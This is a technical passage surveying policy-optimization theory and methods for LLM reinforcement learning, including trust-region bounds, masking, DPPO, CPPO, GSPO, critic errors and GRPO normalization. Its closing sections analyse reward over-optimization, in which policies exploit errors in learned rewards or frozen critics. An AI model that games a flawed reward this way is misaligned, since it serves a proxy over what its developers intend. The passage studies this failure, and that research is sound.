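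Such a response is an extreme case. Averaged over the old policy's responses, the product and the surrogate's version of it both equal 1, so increases for some responses offset decreases for others. The surrogate is wrong only to the extent that its errors are correlated with the reward.

To find the size of this error, split the product one token at a time. For two tokens, ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1)ρ₂ + (ρ₂ − 1). Qi and colleagues repeat this step for all H tokens and obtain a performance-difference identity for text:

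$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=L(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\rho_h-1)\Big(\prod_{j>h}\rho_j-1\Big)\Big]$$

The last term is the gap. It multiplies the change at each token by the combined change at all later tokens, so it is zero if the policy changes at only one token.

The earlier update of the toy model raised the probability of opening with "1" from 0.5 to 0.55 and the probability of then writing "2" from 0.8 to 0.83. The ratios for "12" are 1.1 and 1.0375, and the old policy writes "12" with probability 0.4. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.0375) = 0.055. The true gain is 0.0565, which is larger by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.0375 = 0.0015.

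### A penalty that grows with the square of the length

The classical bound on the gap depends on ε, the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions across all states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the argument has three steps.

1. In any state, the average of |ρ_h − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2ε.
2. The average of |∏ρ_j − 1| over all continuations is twice the distance between the policies' distributions over continuations. That distance is at most the sum of the distances at the H − h remaining tokens, so the average is at most 2(H − h)ε.
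3. The product of these two limits, added up over all steps, is 2H(H − 1)ε².

This gives the guarantee

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;L(\pi)-2H(H-1)\,\epsilon^2$$

The penalty grows with H² because every pair of tokens contributes to it. For the toy update, ε is 0.05, so the penalty is 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.05² = 0.01. The surrogate gain is 0.055, so the true gain is at least 0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045.

For long responses, the penalty is usually far larger than any possible gain. At each step, the update moves at most a fraction ε of the probability to better tokens, whose values are at most 1 higher, so the surrogate gain is at most Hε. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if ε is below 1/(2(H − 1)). That limit is 0.5 for the toy model but about 0.00012 for a response of 4,096 tokens.

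Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty does not contain H². In the second step of the argument, they use the fact that a total variation distance is at most 1, which gives a penalty of 4D, where D is the expected sum of the distances at all tokens of a response. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also relies on this bound. However, the bound can never guarantee an improvement, because the first step limits the surrogate gain to 2D, half the penalty.

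### Tighter bounds at 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive several tighter bounds in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* and compare them for a response of 4,096 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. Since ε² is at most half the largest KL divergence, the classical penalty is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677.

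The table lists the main bounds, which differ in how they limit the shift in the prefixes that the two policies produce. The last column also uses known total variation distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Limit on the shift in prefixes | Growth with H | Penalty from KL only | Penalty from KL and total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the per-token distances (classical) | H² | 1,677 | 839 |
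| The same sum, but never more than 1 | H | 114 | 80 |
| Square root of the summed KL divergence | H^(3/2) | 35 | 25 |
| Divergence between whole responses | H | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The last row assumes a KL divergence of only 0.01 between whole responses. If every token had a divergence of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41, so most tokens must change far less than the token that changes most.

Li and colleagues call the classical bound of 1,677 vacuous because it exceeds the maximum reward of 1. They describe their own guarantees as "non-vacuous", but 8.2 and 4.1 are vacuous by the same test. If the distance between the distributions over whole responses is 0.05, the expected reward changes by at most 0.05, so a bound of 4.1 on the error in predicting that change is of little use.

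The surrogate gain would also have to exceed 4.1 before the theorem guaranteed an improvement. If all ratios are close to 1, the gain cannot exceed about 0.07 in this example. The deviations ρ_h − 1 are uncorrelated under the old policy, and the variance of their sum is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02. The sum therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the gain is at most about the product of the two. With ratios close to 1, the bound that equals 8.2 in this example could guarantee an improvement only if the largest KL divergence per token were below about 7 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁴.

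The theorem also requires the limit on KL divergence to hold in every context the policy can reach, including those that never appear in a batch.

### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' training method, Trust Region Masking, compares the old and new next-token distributions at every position of each sampled response. If the largest KL divergence exceeds a threshold, the algorithm leaves the whole response out of the gradient. It still averages over the full batch, so a rejected response counts as zero.

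Li and colleagues argue that removing only the offending tokens would not be enough, because the two policies would remain as far apart as before. But removing whole responses does not bring the policies closer either. They acknowledge that, as a result, the error bound applies only when the precondition holds, in which case the mask removes nothing. When the precondition fails, even a low rejection rate does not mean that the masked surrogate is close to the full one.

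They therefore use masking only to test the precondition and to keep extreme ratios out of the gradient. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70%, although a single rejected response proves that the precondition fails.

A second guarantee does not need the precondition. It takes the surrogate gain on accepted responses and subtracts the rejection rate, the distance between the distributions over whole responses, and a bound on the error for accepted responses. If the algorithm rejects 30% of responses, the surrogate gain must exceed 0.3 in a single update to guarantee any improvement, which is a large gain when rewards range from 0 to 1.

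Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2025 AIME competition. During training, they tracked the difference between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software. PPO's clipping led to a larger difference and lower scores than unclipped importance ratios did. Masking kept the difference small and the scores rising with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest KL divergence in a response or 0.001 on the average. When both limits were doubled, masking worked only if they were applied together.

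The experiment supports masking as a way to stabilize training, but it does not show that the theorem justifies masking. At 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.05 per token would make the classical penalty about 840,000.

A limit on the largest divergence also rejects long responses more often, because they have more tokens that can exceed it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the algorithm accepts about 90% of 1,000-token responses but only about 20% of 16,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose length-neutral versions that use averages, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also accepts or rejects responses by their average divergence. A tight limit on the average can also fail. In earlier runs described in *FlashREINFORCE*, the algorithm accepted a response only if the geometric mean of its ratios was between 0.999 and 1.001. It rejected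 up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

### Judging a change by one sampled token

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio PPO clips is also a poor measure of how much the policy changes at a single step. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token it sampled, and that value depends heavily on the token's probability under the old policy.

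Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update if the advantage is positive, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping interval, although 19% of the probability has moved.

Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio test with a limit δ on a divergence D between the two distributions. It multiplies each token's term in the objective by

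$$M_h=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_h(\rho_h-1)>0 \text{ and } D_h>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first condition holds when the update would move the token's probability further from its old value, so DPPO never blocks an update that moves it back.

Computing D exactly for every token in the vocabulary takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use approximations. The simplest is |π(a | s) − π_old(a | s)| for the sampled token a. It can miss changes among the other tokens, such as when two of them swap probabilities and the sampled token's probability stays the same. A more detailed version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, but it performed about the same in their experiments.

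Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close, but training collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, with methods that used importance ratios without limiting policy change.

The collapse was traced to at most 0.5% of the updates, in which a negative advantage had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training, but blocking only those with a drop of more than 0.8 did not. In a separate experiment, removing the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 substantially sped up learning, which supports the view that clipping restricts low-probability tokens too much.

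In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than a version of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. It also raised the reward faster in two experiments with learned reward models.

DPPO does not enforce the theorem's trust region because, as with clipping, updates from other samples can still move the distribution past the limit. It also permits changes that are very large by the theorem's standards. In a later comparison, researchers ran DPPO with δ = 0.15 and responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. At that length, a total variation distance of 0.15 in every state would make the quadratic penalty about 2.9 million.

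### Limits that depend on position

The same threshold for every token ignores an asymmetry in the performance-difference identity. A change at the first token affects the context of all later tokens, while a change at the last token affects nothing after it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore make DPPO stricter near the start of a response. Their method, CPPO, applies two conditions to any update that moves a token's probability further from its old value:

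$$w_hD_h\le\delta,\qquad \sum_{j\le h}w_jD_j\;\le\;\delta+\delta_b\sum_{j<h}w_j$$

The weight w falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so the limit on D rises from δ to 1.25δ. The second condition limits the average divergence over the whole prefix to roughly δ_b.

For example, let δ = 0.15 and δ_b = 0.015, and ignore the small change in the weights over the first 100 tokens. If the average divergence over those tokens is 0.015, the limit for the next token stays at 0.15. If the average is 0.016, the total divergence is 0.1 above what δ_b allows, and the limit for the next token falls to 0.05.

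Mao and colleagues prove an improvement bound with a penalty of 2H(H − 1)δδ_b/w_min, where w_min is the lowest weight. With these settings and w_min = 0.8, the penalty is one eighth of that for a uniform limit, but it is still about 360,000 at 8,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that both conditions hold along every response the old policy can generate, while the algorithm only removes some tokens from the gradient.

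The evidence for CPPO is therefore experimental. Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Masking by largest KL (Li and colleagues) | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
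| Masking by average KL (Li and colleagues) | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO (Qi and colleagues) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO's largest lead over DPPO, 5.6 points, came in the run with the longest responses, up to about 16,000 tokens. This fits the theory, but that run also used the largest model. Masking by the largest KL divergence did worst in that run, with little more than half of GRPO's score, perhaps because this method is biased against long responses.

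Some of the differences are small. CPPO beat the next-best method on the 1.7B-Base model by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points that each of the 90 problems in three years of AIME is worth. The comparison with DPPO is closely matched, since both methods used the same divergence measure and threshold δ. When Mao and colleagues randomly shuffled the position-dependent limits within each response, the results worsened, which suggests that the order matters.

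### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, take a different approach and replace the token ratios with one ratio per response. They argue that the scorer rewards whole responses, so the correction for old data should also apply to whole responses. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\rho_h\Big)^{1/H}$$

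In the original experiments, GSPO clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios at 0.9997 and 1.0004. It therefore clips a 1,000-token response whose token ratios are all 1.01 if the advantage is positive, whereas standard PPO clips none of the tokens.

The geometric mean keeps s in a similar range for short and long responses, but the probability ratio for the whole response is s^H. At the upper limit of 1.0004, a 1,000-token response is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, and a 10,000-token response is 55 times as likely. A token with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 0.5 also cancel out, leaving s unchanged. Zheng and colleagues support GSPO with an argument about importance sampling and with experiments, but do not prove that it improves the policy.

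In the GSPO paper's experiments, GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it discarded about 100 times as many tokens. It also remained stable on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network, called experts, for each token. After one update of such a model, about 10% of the experts it selects for the same response can change, which makes individual token ratios fluctuate strongly. GRPO needed a procedure that reuses the old selection of experts, but GSPO did not.

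The benefit may come from excluding responses rather than reweighting them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the importance weights, keeping the clipping in both, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) fixed the importance ratio at 1 and excluded responses whose average token likelihood was extreme. Training was about as stable as with GRPO, but GRPO with the ratio fixed at 1 collapsed without this filter.

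### Data that is off-policy before any update

Even before the first gradient step, the sampling and training programs assign slightly different probabilities to each token, partly because of rounding errors. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Many sampling programs also store numbers at lower precision to save time and memory.

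The sampling and training programs usually assign a token nearly the same probability, but in a mixture-of-experts model a rounding error can change which experts process a token and make the difference large. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO clips only ratios below 1 − ε, so this numerical error multiplies the token's gradient by 900.

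Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the mismatch into two parts. Let q be the sampling program's probabilities and π_old the training program's probabilities for the same weights. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

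The numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant during training, but the policy lag grows with each update until the sampling program receives new weights. The lag can also compound, because a biased update increases the lag, which then biases the next update.

Li, Zhou and Lan trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training. The sampling program used 8-bit numbers in one setting and kept the initial weights throughout in another.

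| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampling | Accuracy with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain policy gradient) | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The score is the gradient of log π(a | s), and score centering subtracts its average under the sampling program's probabilities. This average is zero if the data come from the current policy. Otherwise, it pushes the policy toward or away from the sampling program's distribution, even when all tokens have the same advantage. Centering removes most of the harm from low precision but is not enough when the weights are outdated.

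PPO clipping failed with outdated weights because it measured ratios against the training program's policy at the start of each batch instead of the policy that wrote the responses. This let the policy drift further from the sampling program's policy with every batch. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with DPPO, their otherwise stable method, which collapsed when they measured divergence from recomputed probabilities instead of the sampling program's. Using the sampling program's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate takes about 25% of the training compute.

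Importance sampling fails when a few tokens dominate the weighted average. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. In a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li, Zhou and Lan found that training began to deviate at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Their method combines centering with clipping relative to the model weights used for sampling, and sends new weights to the sampling program when the effective sample size reaches this limit. In the smaller model, the method reached 31.7% with outdated weights, about the same as importance sampling with centering.

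None of these per-token corrections restores the full importance weight of a response. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they correct the distribution of the next token but not that of the prefix. The numerical discrepancy also makes the penalty in the improvement bounds positive before the first gradient step.

### Step sizes that shrink with length

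Response length limits the size of a safe update even if every sample comes from the current policy. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) analyzes training on a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, exact gradients and no clipping. Each update moves the parameters by a distance η in a direction w.

Let g⁺ be the average gradient of log π(y | x) over correct responses y to the prompt x, and g⁻ the average over incorrect ones. Their difference is the gradient gap, and the policy gradient is J(1 − J) times this gap, where J is the success rate. The alignment m is the component of the gradient gap along w. Suk and Duan prove that one update changes the log-odds of success, log(J/(1 − J)), by at least

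$$m\,\eta-\Big(L_pH+\frac{G^2\bar H}{1-J}\Big)\eta^2$$

Here H is the maximum response length, H̄ is a measure of typical length, G bounds the gradient of a token's log-probability, and L_p measures how quickly that gradient changes. The first term is the progress from moving in a good direction, and the second is the possible harm from moving too far. Progress is guaranteed only if η is small enough that the first term exceeds the second.

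With m = G = 1, a success rate of 50% and a negligible L_p, the convergence theorem allows a step of at most 0.00025 for a typical length of 1,000 tokens and 0.000025 for 10,000 tokens. For the plain policy gradient, the size of the gradient gap cancels out, so the learning rate itself must shrink in proportion to 1/H̄.

The dependence on length is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suk and Duan construct an example in which every update points in a good direction, but steps larger than a constant times m/H make the success rate fall with every update and approach zero. This can happen when incorrect responses vary much more than correct ones, which they consider likely for language models because there are usually many more ways to be wrong. If the steps are small enough and the alignment stays above a fixed positive level, the error rate instead falls exponentially toward zero.

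This may explain why GRPO's division by response length helps stabilize training. It reduces the step in proportion to 1/H̄, as the theorem requires. Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, would need a lower learning rate for longer responses.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which has the opposite effect when the success rate J is high. The safe step is proportional to 1 − J, but GRPO's step is proportional to √(J(1 − J)). At a success rate of 99%, these factors are 0.01 and about 0.1, so the step may be ten times too large. Suk and Duan suggest that this could be why training sometimes stalls below 100%.

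They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment roughly as the theory predicts. This result supports their account of what drives progress but does not test the predicted limit on step size for longer responses.

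## Errors from the learned value estimate and the learned reward

Even a very small update can make the policy worse if the advantages behind it are wrong. In a linear MDP, OPPO+ can compute a bound on its prediction error, but a language model's critic has no such bound, and nearly every long prefix it evaluates is new. In many runs the reward also comes from a trained network, which adds a second source of error.

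### How accurate critics are

With text, researchers can at least check a critic afterward. They return to any prefix, have the policy finish the response many times, and take the average reward as the true value. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for the critic of a PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It used 256 continuations per reasoning step, which keeps the standard error at about 0.03 or less.

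The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65%. In some of the other cases, the critic rated hopeless prefixes as promising or promising ones as hopeless. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five next steps from the same prefix and compared the step the critic rated highest with the step that had the highest true value. For most of training, the critic picked the best step about as often as random guessing would.

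The usual diagnostic, explained variance, did not reveal this failure. It is 1 minus the variance of the prediction error divided by the variance of the target, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 for these critics. A critic can have high explained variance and still be unable to tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose a policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the choice of the next step moves these rates up or down by 5 points. A critic that recognizes only the problem then explains 98% of the variance in the true values.

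Later critics did little better. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs per size. The error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between runs. On test problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 tokens, the bound of Döring and colleagues is vacuous until the advantage bias falls to 0.005, about one-fiftieth of that typical error. The critic picked the best of two, four and eight candidate continuations 60%, 39% and 20% of the time, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for guessing.

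Shan and colleagues suspect that such a critic is limited in what it can compute, because it produces its prediction in a single pass with a fixed number of sequential steps. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no network of this kind can compute the value for some decision problems, however large it is. They therefore built a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It picked the best of eight candidates 33% of the time, and its error fell as its size increased. However, the theory concerns worst cases, and limited expressiveness alone would not explain why runs of the same size had such different results, so some of the difficulty must lie in the training.

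Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the true value often jumped from one point in a response to the next while the critic's prediction barely moved, a pattern they call value flattening. They estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses from a PPO run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Two other papers from 2026, *SPPO* and *TPPO*, show similar cases. In *SPPO*, the predictions for correct and incorrect responses to ten sampled problems were hard to tell apart until the last few tokens. *TPPO* gives examples of steps where the critic predicted a rise in value and the true value fell, or the reverse.

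Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the critic's training target. With one final reward R and λ = 1, every token of a response has the same target, and the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(V_h-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(V_h-\bar V)^2$$

V_h is the prediction at token h, and V̄ is the average prediction for the response. The last term penalizes any variation in the predictions within a response. With unlimited data this penalty would be harmless, because the true values minimize the expected squared loss. But long prefixes almost never recur, so a flexible critic can reduce its training loss to zero by predicting the same value, the response's final reward, at every token.

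Their remedy trains the critic at only three points in each response, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the tokens, plus one near the end of very long responses. This lowered the value error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position, and raised the policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6%. Three randomly chosen points restrict the penalty just as much, but with them the average score was only 36.6%, so the spacing of the points or the coverage of the response's end must also matter.

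### When critic errors reach the policy

The harm from these errors depends on λ, the parameter of generalized advantage estimation. At λ = 1, the critic's prediction for the current prefix is only a baseline. Its error cancels in the expected gradient as long as the samples come from the current policy, but it still adds noise in a finite batch. According to Li and colleagues, after the first update on a batch, a wrong prediction can also flip an advantage's sign and so change which clipping limit applies.

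When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes the critic's predictions for later prefixes, which contain the chosen token. In the toy model, the true advantages of opening with "1" and "2" are +0.4 and −0.4. A flat critic that predicts 0.4 everywhere gives average estimates of +0.4λ and −0.4λ. If n tokens separate the choice from the reward, the factor becomes λⁿ. At the common setting λ = 0.95, this factor is 0.006 after 100 tokens, so a flat critic removes most of the signal for early tokens.

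An error in the critic can reverse the sign of the advantage estimate. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 after an opening "1" and 0.5 after an opening "2", and its predictions stay at these values until the reward arrives n tokens later. The estimate for "1" is then −0.1 + 0.5λⁿ, which is negative when n is 32 or more.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe failure of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter model. The critic started as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score only finished responses and tends to give incomplete ones low scores, so the copied critic's predictions rose steadily along each response. This made every token look like an improvement, especially the early ones. The responses became much shorter, and the model solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

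They first trained the critic alone on responses from the unchanged policy. They also set λ = 1 in the critic's targets while leaving it below 1 for the policy. With both changes, the score rose to 41.9%. The toy example contradicts their argument that any critic can be used in the policy's estimate without adding bias. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) correctly states that the estimate at λ < 1 is biased unless the critic is exact at every prefix the policy visits.

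Yu Yue, Yufeng Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ that depends on the response length L:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, regardless of the response's length. With their setting of α = 0.05, this weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. The method still reached 60% on AIME 2024, which would be hard to explain if the critic's value estimates were uninformative in the middle of a response. Without the initial critic training, it reached 11%. Qi and colleagues use α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8%.

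They also found that high explained variance can be uninformative. If the critic's target uses λ < 1, the target contains the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to predict. In their test with λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable. Low values are still informative. *T1* (2026) describes training runs for a 27-billion-parameter agent in which the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was 10 times the policy's. This means the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the rewards. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised explained variance to 0.11.

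### What a group average removes and adds

GRPO avoids these problems because its group average needs no second network and is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's true value. But it uses the same average at every later token, where the true value may be very different, so it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which shrinks each advantage slightly. For a group of G responses,

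$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\Big(r_i-\text{mean of the other } G-1 \text{ rewards}\Big)$$

The average of the others does not depend on response i, so the expected gradient is exactly 1 − 1/G times the true gradient. A slightly higher learning rate corrects for this.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a more serious change. *SocialRL* (2026) gives a theorem that GRPO recovers the policy gradient's direction up to a positive scale factor, with an error of order 1/G. That is reassuring for one prompt, but the factor differs between prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate J, the true gradient is J(1 − J) times the gradient gap. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves √(J(1 − J)) times the gap, which is the gradient of a different objective:

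$$\frac{\nabla J}{\sqrt{J(1-J)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{J}\,\big)$$

GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √J over prompts, where J is the success rate on a prompt, rather than the average success rate. Suppose the model can improve from 1% to 5% on one prompt or from 50% to 60% on another. The second improvement produces more correct answers, but the first raises its prompt's term in GRPO's objective by 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the second. A theorem about GRPO's objective therefore does not directly limit the loss in expected reward. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by leaving out the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

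The distortion can be larger when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a bonus for diverse answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training settles in one such case. With four responses per group, the calculated value is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

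Another reported bias is less harmful than it sounds. Training programs often drop groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are wrong on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not correct them. With groups of two, for example, every remaining group has one correct and one incorrect response, so the correct one always gets an advantage of +0.5. Its true advantage is 0.9 on a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.1 on a prompt with a 90% success rate. But the dropped groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so before clipping and normalization, the expected gradient still points in the true direction and each prompt keeps its proper weight.

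The table compares group averages with critics in the same or similar experiments. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Experiment | Group average | Critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32B, AIME | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.9 |
| *VAPO*, 32B, AIME 2024 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Shan and colleagues, 8B, six benchmarks | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 4B, seven benchmarks | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
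| Li and colleagues, 8B, seven benchmarks | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |

In the experiment by Shan and colleagues, the ordinary critic already had the separate initial training that Yuan and colleagues recommend. *VAPO* also changes parts of PPO unrelated to the critic, and its group-average result comes from an earlier paper. Still, in every row a carefully trained critic beats the group average, while an ordinary critic is at best slightly ahead of it. Kazemnejad and colleagues improved on both the ordinary critic and the group average by replacing the critic with nine extra continuations sampled from each step. Each iteration took up to five times as long, but the runs matched PPO's best accuracy in a third to two thirds of the time PPO took.

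These results do not settle whether the network or the training recipe is at fault. Using a critic and one response per prompt, Qi and colleagues matched or exceeded the results of a group average of 16 responses, with the same total number of responses. Their critic is an ordinary one-pass network, but its output always stays within the range of possible rewards. OPPO+ similarly truncates its value estimates. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise attributes the instability to the update recipe and reports less instability when policy updates are small and low in variance.

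### From supplied reward to true reward

Training maximizes the learned reward, so the policy can gain by exploiting errors in that reward. It gains nothing in the long run from exploiting errors in a critic that serves only as a baseline, because such a critic leaves the objective unchanged.

OPPO+'s regret bound holds even if an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, so a flawed or shifting reward does not invalidate it. But the bound concerns the rewards that the learner receives. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the supplied one, and J and Ĵ a policy's expected total under each. For the best policy π* under the true reward and the learned policy π̂, adding and subtracting Ĵ gives

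$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is at most the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible supplied reward, and therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r]}_{\substack{\text{underrating of}\\ \text{the best policy}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r]}_{\substack{\text{overrating of the}\\ \text{learned policy}}}$$

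Convergence theorems for PPO concern only the optimization error. How much the learned reward overrates the policy's outputs depends on the learned policy, so this overrating can grow while the optimization error shrinks.

Suppose a base model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.5, incorrectly with probability 0.499, and with probability 0.001 produces odd text that the reward model overrates. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the supplied rewards r̂ are 1, 0 and 1.5. After exact multiplicative updates with total step size η, each probability is proportional to its initial value times exp(ηr̂).

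| Total step size η | Supplied reward | Optimization error | Overrating | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.43 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 0.14 |

The supplied reward rises throughout, as the theory guarantees for exact updates, but the true reward peaks early and then falls far below its starting level. Testing the reward model on the base model's own responses would have shown that it overrated them by only 0.0015 on average.

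### Measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings of every policy would have been too expensive, so a large fixed reward model stood in for the human raters. It labeled the data for smaller reward models, and the policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell, even though the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fit the large model's score:

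$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{initial}})}$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models and more preference data moved the peak to a larger d but did not remove it.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a different kind of policy, a continuous flow language model, by sending gradients directly through a critic whose output acts as the reward. On an arithmetic puzzle, the policy exploited a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, and starting with a better critic did not prevent this. Retraining the critic after every policy update kept its values realistic. PPO uses only the critic's score, not its gradient, so it would probably find flaws in the critic more slowly.

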